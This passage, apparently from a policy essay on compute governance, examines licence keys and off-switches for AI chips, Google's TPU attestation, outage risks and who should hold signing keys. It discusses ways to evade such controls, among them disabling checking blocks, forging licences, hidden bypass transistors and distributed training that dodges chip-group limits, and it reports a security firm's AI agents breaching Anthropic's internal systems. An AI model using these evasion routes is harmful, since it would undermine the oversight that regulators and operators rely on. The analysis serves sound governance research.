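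The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports no major disruption, but describes an administrator whose older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains and a user whose router recognised only the old key.

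Even this successful change took about two and a half years from the creation of the new key. A regulator that discovered its key had been stolen could not wait that long, so its chips would need to accept a spare key from the start. In 2020 ICANN was still considering a standby key, and Davies pointed out that it would have to be stored separately to survive a disaster that destroyed the main key.

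### Thousands of locks on one chip

Splitting the key does not stop a chip's owner from attacking the circuit that checks the signature. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025) describes a design meant to withstand such an attack by a secret project that has a billion dollars and wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

Petrie uses the term "security blocks" for the thousands of licence-checking circuits on each chip. Each block goes through the licence cycle separately. It also does a job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data, until its allowance runs out. An attacker who disabled one check would gain little, because the other blocks would still stop and the chip's results would be wrong. Petrie suggests placing the checking transistors right beside the ones that do useful work, so that trying to cut out the check would risk ruining the chip.

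Petrie offers a design and cost estimates but no prototype or simulation. Ten thousand blocks would contain about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the number in an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that, once chip companies have developed mechanisms of this kind, it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

Issuing the licences could be harder than building the blocks. Each block has its own random number, so each needs its own licence. To calculate the odds of a repeated number, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences a day for every block. That would require about 23,000 signatures a second, compared with two a second if each chip needed only one licence every six days. With a threshold of three, three holders would have to work on every signature. The regulator could instead sign one fingerprint covering all the numbers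 from a chip, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its own number was included.

Much of the theft objection does not apply to the off-switch, because a thief with the licence key cannot alter the chip or read its data. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit how many chips one stolen key could unlock.

But the design strengthens the outage objection, because the chip needs practically every block to accept its licence. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of rejecting a valid licence, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have at least one rejection in about 1 per cent of renewals. A block could try again after a temporary fault, but a permanent defect could disable an otherwise sound chip. The maker could let the chip bypass faulty blocks, but attackers would try to exploit the bypass. Petrie also proposes sensors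 that reset a block's allowance when they detect voltage tampering, and a false alarm could stop a lawful chip.

Petrie would protect against a broken algorithm by mixing several kinds of block on one chip, including some that use no cryptography. In one version, a block stores 10,000 secret bits that the licence issuer also knows. The block picks 50 of them at random for each licence, and the licence must reveal those bits. An attacker who had recorded about 100 licences would know up to half the bits and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to fake a licence, which would take about a year at one guess a second.

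The drawback is that the issuer must keep a copy of every such block's secret, as RSA did with its SecurID tokens. A thief would need the secrets for every kind of block to fully unlock the chip, but losing the secrets for just one kind could permanently disable the chip.

The sovereignty objection also becomes stronger, because a country that fell out with the key holder could not remove the check with new firmware. It would need a local key built into the chips before it bought them.

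### Flexible rules and narrow ones

Petrie and colleagues' flexible system would let key holders change the rules after a chip is sold. They could update a separate guarantee processor to replace a broken signature method or correct a bad rule, which is impossible with circuits fixed at the factory. The system need not enforce rules. In its mildest form, the processor would only produce signed reports, encrypted so that only the intended recipient could read them.

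Key holders could also use this flexibility to add powers. They could later send a rule that stops a chip sold with only a reporting rule. *Technical Options* proposes that the processor accept an update only if the required parties authorised it, so a buyer should care at least as much about who those parties are as about the rules on the day of sale. Ansari warns that the processor would be a single point of failure. If several chips shared one processor, a fault in it could stop them all. Ansari also warns that nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip.

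Researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy held a workshop in August 2024, and its report, by O'Gara and colleagues, describes narrower controls. It treats reporting separately from enforcement, and suggests licences only if the risks warrant them or the chips' users are less trusted. One option is to limit how many chips can work together. Encrypted links could let chips verify which others they are connected to and reject any group above a set size. Leading developers sometimes train on more than 100,000 H100s, while a hospital might use eight. A limit of a few thousand would block the largest training runs without affecting the hospital, even if the licence server failed.

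The limit would not stop anyone from running a dangerous model that already existed, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A developer might also get around the limit by spreading training over many smaller groups of chips. Ansari counts such distributed training among the main threats to controls based on computing power.

### Limits on a key's power

Read-only reporting offers the strongest protection against outages and kill switches, because the outsider cannot stop anything. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works this way. Surveillance remains a worry, but a guarantee processor could reduce it by reporting only that a training run stayed within a legal limit, without revealing the underlying measurements. The regulator, however, cannot directly stop an operator who ignores it, and has to rely on inspections, fines or a ban on future sales.

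Long licences with early renewal keep the power to stop chips but allow time for repairs. They also make a shared key more practical. A four-day delay like the one in 2020 would be harmless with month-long licences renewed halfway through their term, but would stop a fleet on daily licences. However, with month-long licences, a barred developer could keep computing for up to a month.

An unlicensed chip could also slow down instead of stopping. If it ran at a tenth of its normal speed, an operator might keep essential services going by shutting down everything else. This would help little with a service that needs an answer within milliseconds. A million chips at a tenth of their speed could also still do as much arithmetic as 100,000 at full speed, enough for a very large training run. Slowing the links between chips instead would hinder training more and small jobs less.

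A public log of every signature would help expose theft and secret misuse. Web browsers already rely on such logs for the certificates that identify websites. Chips would accept a licence or firmware file only with proof that it appeared in a log that anyone could read and nobody could quietly alter. This would stop a thief from forging licences unnoticed or a government from secretly ordering special firmware for one ministry. Enforcement would suffer slightly, because a company under investigation could see what the regulator had signed. The log would also have to stay online, or new licences would fail. A refusal produces no signature, so the log would not show that a regulator was withholding licences unfairly unless the law required it to sign and publish every refusal.

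Publishing the firmware's source code would address suspicions of hidden backdoors like those China raised about the H20. Anyone could then review the code, though a review would not reveal hidden circuits. IANA already publishes the software for its key ceremonies. Publication would weaken enforcement only a little, because a chip would still reject a modified version without a valid signature. Attackers could search the code for flaws, and AI models have made such searches much cheaper, but the operators and the regulator could search it too.

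A veto on updates would protect an operator from harmful firmware sent by a thief or by a key holder under a foreign government's orders. S3NS has this protection because it decides whether to install Google's updates. But a veto would also let an operator block a tighter rule or keep an old version with a loophole. A regulator could instead let the operator delay an update for, say, 90 days to inspect the code and go to court. That would preserve most of the outside control but leave known security flaws open for longer. Even a permanent veto would not protect the operator from being refused a licence.

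## Chips designed and operated by the same company

S3NS can reject a Google update because Google supplies the technology but S3NS runs it. In its own data centres, Google does both. It designs its AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), signs the firmware, operates the machines and trains its Gemini models on them. Amazon does much the same with Trainium, and Microsoft with Maia. Most objections to governance keys assume that a chip maker sells to someone else, so they are not equally strong for these in-house accelerators.

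### Who holds the keys on a TPU

Google protects its servers with a security chip called Titan, which sits between a processor and the memory holding its start-up firmware. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, the processor can be an ordinary one or an accelerator for machine learning. Each time the machine powers on:

1. Titan holds the main processor in reset while it tests its own memory for tampering.
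2. Code fixed in Titan's silicon checks the signature on Titan's firmware.
3. That firmware checks the signature on the main processor's start-up firmware.
4. If everything passes, Titan lets the processor start.

Google keeps the key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline hardware security module, and several people must act together to use it. Google also uses a second root of trust, Caliptra, which is built into the processor's silicon. Google says Caliptra covers TPUs, among other chips.

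Each Titan chip generates its own secret at the factory, in a room that no one enters while this happens. The machine that registers the chip receives only a public key, which goes into a Google database. A thief who copied this database could not use it to impersonate any chip, whereas the thieves who stole RSA's SecurID seeds got the secrets themselves.

A second set of checks determines whether a machine gets work. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* explains that the job scheduler sends the machine a fresh random number, collects signed measurements of its software and compares them with a signed policy for that machine. If the measurements don't match the policy, the machine receives no jobs or user data. Google's internal certificate authority also gives each machine a credential for communicating with other machines. Titan decrypts the credential only if the machine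 has started the right software, and Google can revoke old credentials to exclude machines that still run a vulnerable version.

This is close to a usage licence that Google issues to itself. It disproves the claim that a large cloud cannot run on signed permissions, but it is not the kind of kill switch that worries critics, because no outsider takes part. Google kept the checks from depending on a distant server, because looking up a key server for every check would have made the scheduler less reliable. Instead, each machine stores its own signed policy, the verifying machines get the public keys with their operating system, and Google sends out lists of revoked certificates in advance. A regulator's licence server would bring back this kind of dependence on a distant server.

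Amazon builds its Trainium servers on Nitro, a family of cards and security chips that it also designs. Nitro checks the server's firmware before the main processor starts, and Amazon says its staff have no way to log in to a Nitro server and read a customer's memory. Microsoft helped develop Caliptra and presumably signs the firmware for its Maia chips itself. As far as is publicly known, no regulator holds a key that any of these chips check.

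### TPUs in other companies' data centres

The TPU is becoming less of an in-house chip. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in October 2026 that it had more than 100 significant TPU customers and was now placing TPU systems in customers' own data centres, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Some TPUs already run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in the same week as Kurian's statement, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first big cloud company outside Google to offer them, and a filing by Anthropic showed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them.

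Google also helps others house the chips. It has agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September, according to Dina's *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (2026). Crux AI, a venture backed by the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent, Alphabet, is a new landlord for TPUs. Faisal's *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta is close to renting about 375 megawatts of them for five years. Assuming each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be about 250,000 TPUs. The two companies had not signed the deal by early December.

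Google still kept most of its TPUs for itself in July, according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) reports that Amazon is also expanding the supply of its Trainium chips. In the "AI Factories" it announced in December 2025, Amazon installs its hardware in a customer's building but continues to run it.

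The same TPU can therefore sit in quite different arrangements.

| Where the TPU is | Who trains or runs the AI model | Who operates the chip | Who signs its firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centre, used for Gemini | Google | Google | Google |
| Google's data centre, rented to Anthropic | Anthropic | Google | Google |
| Crux AI's data centre, leased to Meta | Meta | Crux AI or Meta | Presumably Google |
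| Meta's own data centre | Meta | Meta | Presumably Google |

When Meta runs a TPU in its own data centre, one company has designed the chip and another operates it. Google is then a chip supplier like Nvidia, and Meta has the same worries as any chip buyer, made worse because its supplier is also a competitor. A law that exempted all TPUs as in-house chips would soon fail to cover many that other companies operate, so an exemption would have to depend on who operates the chip.

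### What depends on these fleets

Google uses TPUs for Gemini and for the AI features of Search, Photos and Maps. The Gemini app had a billion users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If all the TPUs stopped, Gemini would stop too, and search results and translations would probably get worse. E-mail, file storage and most cloud customers' software would keep running, because they run mainly on ordinary processors.

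That protection depends on where the designer puts the governance key. Titan also secures ordinary servers and network equipment. If a regulator's licence check were in Titan instead of the TPU, a failure could affect nearly everything Google runs, including systems unrelated to AI.

Customers have rented TPUs in Google data centres in countries including the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore and Japan. Haranas quotes Kurian as saying that demand comes from AI laboratories, capital markets and financial institutions, among others. Governments also use Gemini. In December 2025 the US Defense Department chose it as the first model on GenAI.mil, a service meant for about three million military and civilian staff. Some government work would continue if TPUs failed, because the version of Gemini that Google sells for networks cut off from the internet runs on Nvidia chips.

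Financial regulators already treat large cloud providers as critical. In November 2025 the European Union's three financial supervisory authorities named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the bloc's banks, insurers and markets, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these companies and demand information from them. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, also covers cloud providers. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and since January 2025 its Treasury has been able to place suppliers that the financial system relies on under direct oversight.

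Financial regulators mostly want cloud services to keep running. A fail-closed licence would give a bank another cause of failure that neither it nor its cloud provider could repair, while its financial regulator was telling it to reduce such dependencies. An AI regulator would have to settle this conflict with the financial authorities before issuing its first licence.

### The first outsider with a key

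A cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips already relies on an outsider's firmware key, but Google does not rely on one for its TPUs. A regulator that could sign TPU firmware without Google's approval would therefore expose Google to a new kind of risk, so critics of outside control have a stronger case with TPUs than with Nvidia's chips. A key that could only sign licences would add much less risk.

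Google already faces some risk, however. Its own list of threats includes an insider who pushes defective firmware that permanently disables motherboards. A thief with Nvidia's signing key would still have to get the bad file into the data centres of many separate operators, any of which might notice it first. Google controls both the signature and the delivery, so nobody outside the company could stop a bad release before it reached the machines.

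Google says that requiring several people's approval prevents any one employee, or any one hijacked account, from doing this kind of damage. But those people work for the same company, probably log in through the same systems and would all have to obey the same court order. An outside organisation that had to add a second signature would be more independent than another Google employee. Requiring that signature therefore protects an in-house fleet more than it protects operators of Nvidia's chips, though it slows security fixes for both.

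To do its job properly, an outside signer would also have to study the firmware, which would expose valuable secrets to more people. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). He had copied more than 2,000 pages of internal documents to a personal Google Cloud account over almost a year. TechSpot reports that the documents covered Google's TPU systems and the low-level software that coordinates the chips.

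The Ding case makes it hard for Google to argue that only outsiders leak, because Google failed to keep its chip secrets from one of its own engineers. But a regulator's reviewers would add to the number of people with access, since they would not replace any of Google's staff. Neither point has much to do with the keys. Google says it follows the principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Ding's documents would not have let anyone sign firmware, though they might have helped an attacker look for a flaw.

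### How far one mistake spreads

A failed licence server would affect Google's TPUs everywhere, and even a working server could send out a bad rule. The closest large precedent is an update that the security company CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers needed manual repair.

In-house fleets are exposed to this sort of error because all TPUs of one generation share a design, a firmware team and the control system that assigns their work. Google reduces the risk by releasing changes gradually and stopping a release automatically if more machines than usual start to fail attestation. A regulator that sent rules straight to the chips would bypass this protection, so it should give each rule to the operator to introduce in stages, even if that takes several days.

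Most of Google's attestation failures come from bugs in its own software releases, although some could be malicious. A regulator that made licences depend on attestation would presumably refuse them to untampered machines far more often than to tampered ones. Google can tolerate these failures because it tries to repair a failed machine automatically and gives its work to another. A regulator that refused a licence after every failed report would need a similarly quick way to reverse the refusal.

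TPU customers would find it harder to work around an outage than customers who rent Nvidia's chips. Someone running an Nvidia job on Google Cloud can move it to the same kind of chip at Amazon. Moving from a TPU to an Nvidia GPU can mean rewriting and retuning software, which a customer could not do during an outage. Oracle's TPUs will give some customers another place to run their jobs, but only if the fault isn't in the firmware, since Oracle's chips would probably run the same version.

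If a licence check in the firmware broke, Google would recover faster than a cloud company using Nvidia's chips, which would have to wait for Nvidia. Google could write and sign a version without the check and install it within hours or days. In June 2025, its engineers turned off their own broken quota check within 40 minutes. But if Google can remove the licence check in an emergency, it can also remove it at any other time, and only the law would stop it.

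### Who could hide a backdoor

Reber objected to secret backdoors because they work without the user's knowledge or consent. This objection hardly applies to Google's own TPUs, since Google would have to build the governance mechanism itself and would know exactly what it did. But a cloud customer, such as a bank that rents a TPU, cannot read the chip's firmware and would depend on Google to disclose that an outside body could stop the chip.

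The regulator is now the party most exposed to a hidden trick. It would want the check wired into the silicon, as in Petrie's off-switch, so that Google couldn't remove it with new firmware. But Google designs the silicon and could include a few transistors that switched the check off. These would be as hard to find as a hidden circuit in the H20.

Google, which designs and operates its own AI chips, could build in a secret bypass by trusting only a few of its engineers. Nvidia would find this harder, because a bypass would be useful only if its customers knew about it, and a secret shared among dozens of companies is likely to leak. Deliberate sabotage by Google still seems unlikely, because one whistleblower could bring prosecution and the loss of government contracts. A regulator could reduce the risk further by requiring an open design for the checking circuit. Caliptra's design is already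 public, so inspectors would at least know what the circuit should look like.

### Pressure on Google and on its host countries

The more services a company runs on its chips, the greater the worry that a government would misuse its control over them. A government with a licence key for all of Google's TPUs could threaten to disrupt Search and Gemini during a dispute over taxes, news coverage or an election. It might never have to refuse a licence, because a company that answers to shareholders would give in to an implied threat. The government would gain much less influence over public life from holding such a key for a small firm that only trains AI models.

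For other countries, a licence key held by the US government would change less on a TPU than on a chip that a European company owned and ran, because the US government can already order Google to cut off a customer in the Netherlands. With its own key, however, it would no longer need Google's cooperation. It could let a licence lapse while Google's lawyers were still preparing their case, so a promise to fight in court, like the one Microsoft made to its European customers, would lose much of its value.

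If an international body held the keys, the Dutch customer might gain a little protection, but Google would become subject to a foreign authority. American officials would probably object more strongly than European ones, particularly if the fleet also served the US military. Host countries could ask for the local keys or emergency overrides described earlier, but a company that moves work between countries every hour would find thirty national keys awkward to manage.

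### Are AI developers safer holders?

One argument for leaving the keys with the company is that leading AI developers have better security than any new agency could build. For a firmware key in an offline vault, Google's arrangements do look better than what a small regulator could manage in its first year. But two events at other developers in October 2026 suggest that security is weaker in the offices around such a vault.

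The first was at Anthropic. Cathedral, a security start-up only a few months old, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They came in through sales, personnel and IT software made by other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

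Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems. It said they did not reach customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model). Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off access the same day. Anthropic thinks Cathedral overstated what the findings meant for national security and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data.

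This was a friendly intrusion, and nobody has suggested that it came near a signing key. But a hostile group would learn from internal messages and personnel records who looks after the keys and how to approach them. Storm-0558's suspected predecessors looked for that sort of information at Google in 2009.

The second was at OpenAI, where staff found a recording device around 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. Prosecutors say the engineer was not authorised to enter the room, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Officials described an effort to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to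 ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The defence has asked the public to withhold judgement.

TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. A microphone could not have copied a key out of a security module, but it could have picked up a discussion of who held the shares of a key, or of an unfixed flaw.

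The two incidents suggest that "the developer is safer" is too broad a claim. They don't make developers look worse than governments, which have had serious breaches of their own, and both companies noticed something was wrong fairly quickly. Google has spent more than ten years building roots of trust and publishes a good deal about how they work, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing and have far less experience signing chip firmware. OpenAI may soon need that experience, because it has been designing a chip with Broadcom.

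### When the governed company holds the only key

Even if the key were perfectly secure, a company that held it could exempt itself from the rule the key enforces. If a rule limits how large a model Google may train, and Google holds the only key that can permit a larger one, the rule restrains Google only as long as Google chooses to follow it. A few executives could sign a valid exception the week before a rival's launch.

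Self-reporting works better when the company has little to gain from cheating. The Chip Security Act would let American operators certify the location of their own exported chips, and Google has no obvious reason to smuggle its TPUs out of its own buildings. Self-reporting about training would probably be less reliable, because Google has a strong reason to train a better model than its competitors.

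Google's new customers make the conflict worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all compete with Gemini, and all three use TPUs or plan to. If Google issued the licences for large training runs, it would learn when each rival meant to start one and how big it was, and it could find reasons to delay it. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so it might be tempted to approve an Anthropic run that it ought to question. A cloud company can already see a lot about its customers' workloads, but a licensing role would let it use that knowledge to block training runs.

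The mildest remedy is to let an outsider read the same data as Google's scheduler. A regulator could copy the public keys of all new TPUs as they leave the factory, then send its own random numbers to the chips and check the signed replies against a list of approved firmware. It would need to compare the number of keys with the number of chips that TSMC, the manufacturer, had delivered, so that Google could not leave out a few thousand chips. The replies would show only which software had started, so the regulator would also need firmware it could trust to measure whether a training run stayed within its limit.

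Such a scheme would expose a broken promise, but it could not stop Google from doing anything. It would work well with the binding commitment that Petrie and colleagues propose, in which an operator locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed time. Google could undo that lock on an in-house chip by releasing new firmware. Requiring an outside signature only for changes to the small piece of code that enforces the lock would prevent this. The outsider could then delay a change to the rule, but could not stop a running chip or hold up an ordinary security fix.

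### A key for training clusters or for the whole fleet

If a regulator also insists on the power to stop chips, the damage from a failure depends heavily on which chips need a licence. For example, a hypothetical company has two million in-house accelerators, and the key could cover either every chip or only those in its large training clusters. Licences last 24 hours, and chips renew them after 12 hours. The licence server then fails for 18 hours.

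No chip stops in the first 12 hours of the outage. Licences then expire steadily, and half of the covered chips have stopped by the time the server is back.

| Use of the chips | Number of chips | Key for large training clusters | Key for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own training runs | 300,000 | Runs halt | Runs halt |
| Customers' large training runs | 200,000 | Runs halt | Runs halt |
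| Search, maps and an AI assistant | 700,000 | No effect | Half the chips stop |
| Banks, hospitals and other businesses | 600,000 | No effect | Half the chips stop |
| Government services | 200,000 | No effect | Half the chips stop |

With the narrow key, the company and a few large customers lose time, but no hospital is affected. Chips in a training run operate in sync, so the runs halt soon after the twelfth hour and all 500,000 chips sit idle for about six hours. That is three million chip-hours, or $6 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The runs then continue from their last saved copy.

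With the broad key, a million chips have stopped by the eighteenth hour. Large models usually run on groups of chips, and a group fails if one of its chips does, so the services also lose the use of chips that still work. An hour after the first licences expire, 8.3 per cent of the chips have stopped. If expiry times are random, about half of all eight-chip groups then contain a stopped chip (1 − 0.917⁸), and by the eighteenth hour only 0.4 per cent of the groups still work. If the company made the licences in each group expire together, half of the groups would still be running at that hour.

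A narrow key also gives less power to anyone who steals or abuses it. A thief could forge licences for a prohibited training run, and a hostile official could delay the company's next model, but neither could threaten to turn off the company's search engine.

It is hard to decide what counts as a training cluster. Google now makes separate chips for training (the TPU 8t) and for running models (the TPU 8i), so a regulator might put the check only in the 8t. That would be simple to inspect, but the chips' uses can overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of trial answers and learns from the good ones, and an 8i could produce those answers. A company could also use its 8t chips to serve customers when demand was high, and a failed licence would then interrupt their service.

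Counting connected chips is more reliable than going by the model number. In Ironwood, the TPU generation Google announced in 2025, a fast network connects up to 9,216 chips into a group called a pod. Google joins pods over its ordinary data-centre network to train larger models, so a check on the fast links alone would never count chips beyond one pod. The regulator would also need a rule for traffic between pods, which Google's own network equipment would have to enforce.

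When a licence expired, the chips could fall back to a limit on group size, like the one O'Gara and colleagues describe, instead of stopping. A training run across several pods would halt, but a model serving a bank from eight chips would keep running, even if those eight had been part of the training cluster an hour earlier. This would remove nearly all the danger to public services. The regulator would still need a court order, or someone to cut the power, to stop a dangerous model the company had already trained.
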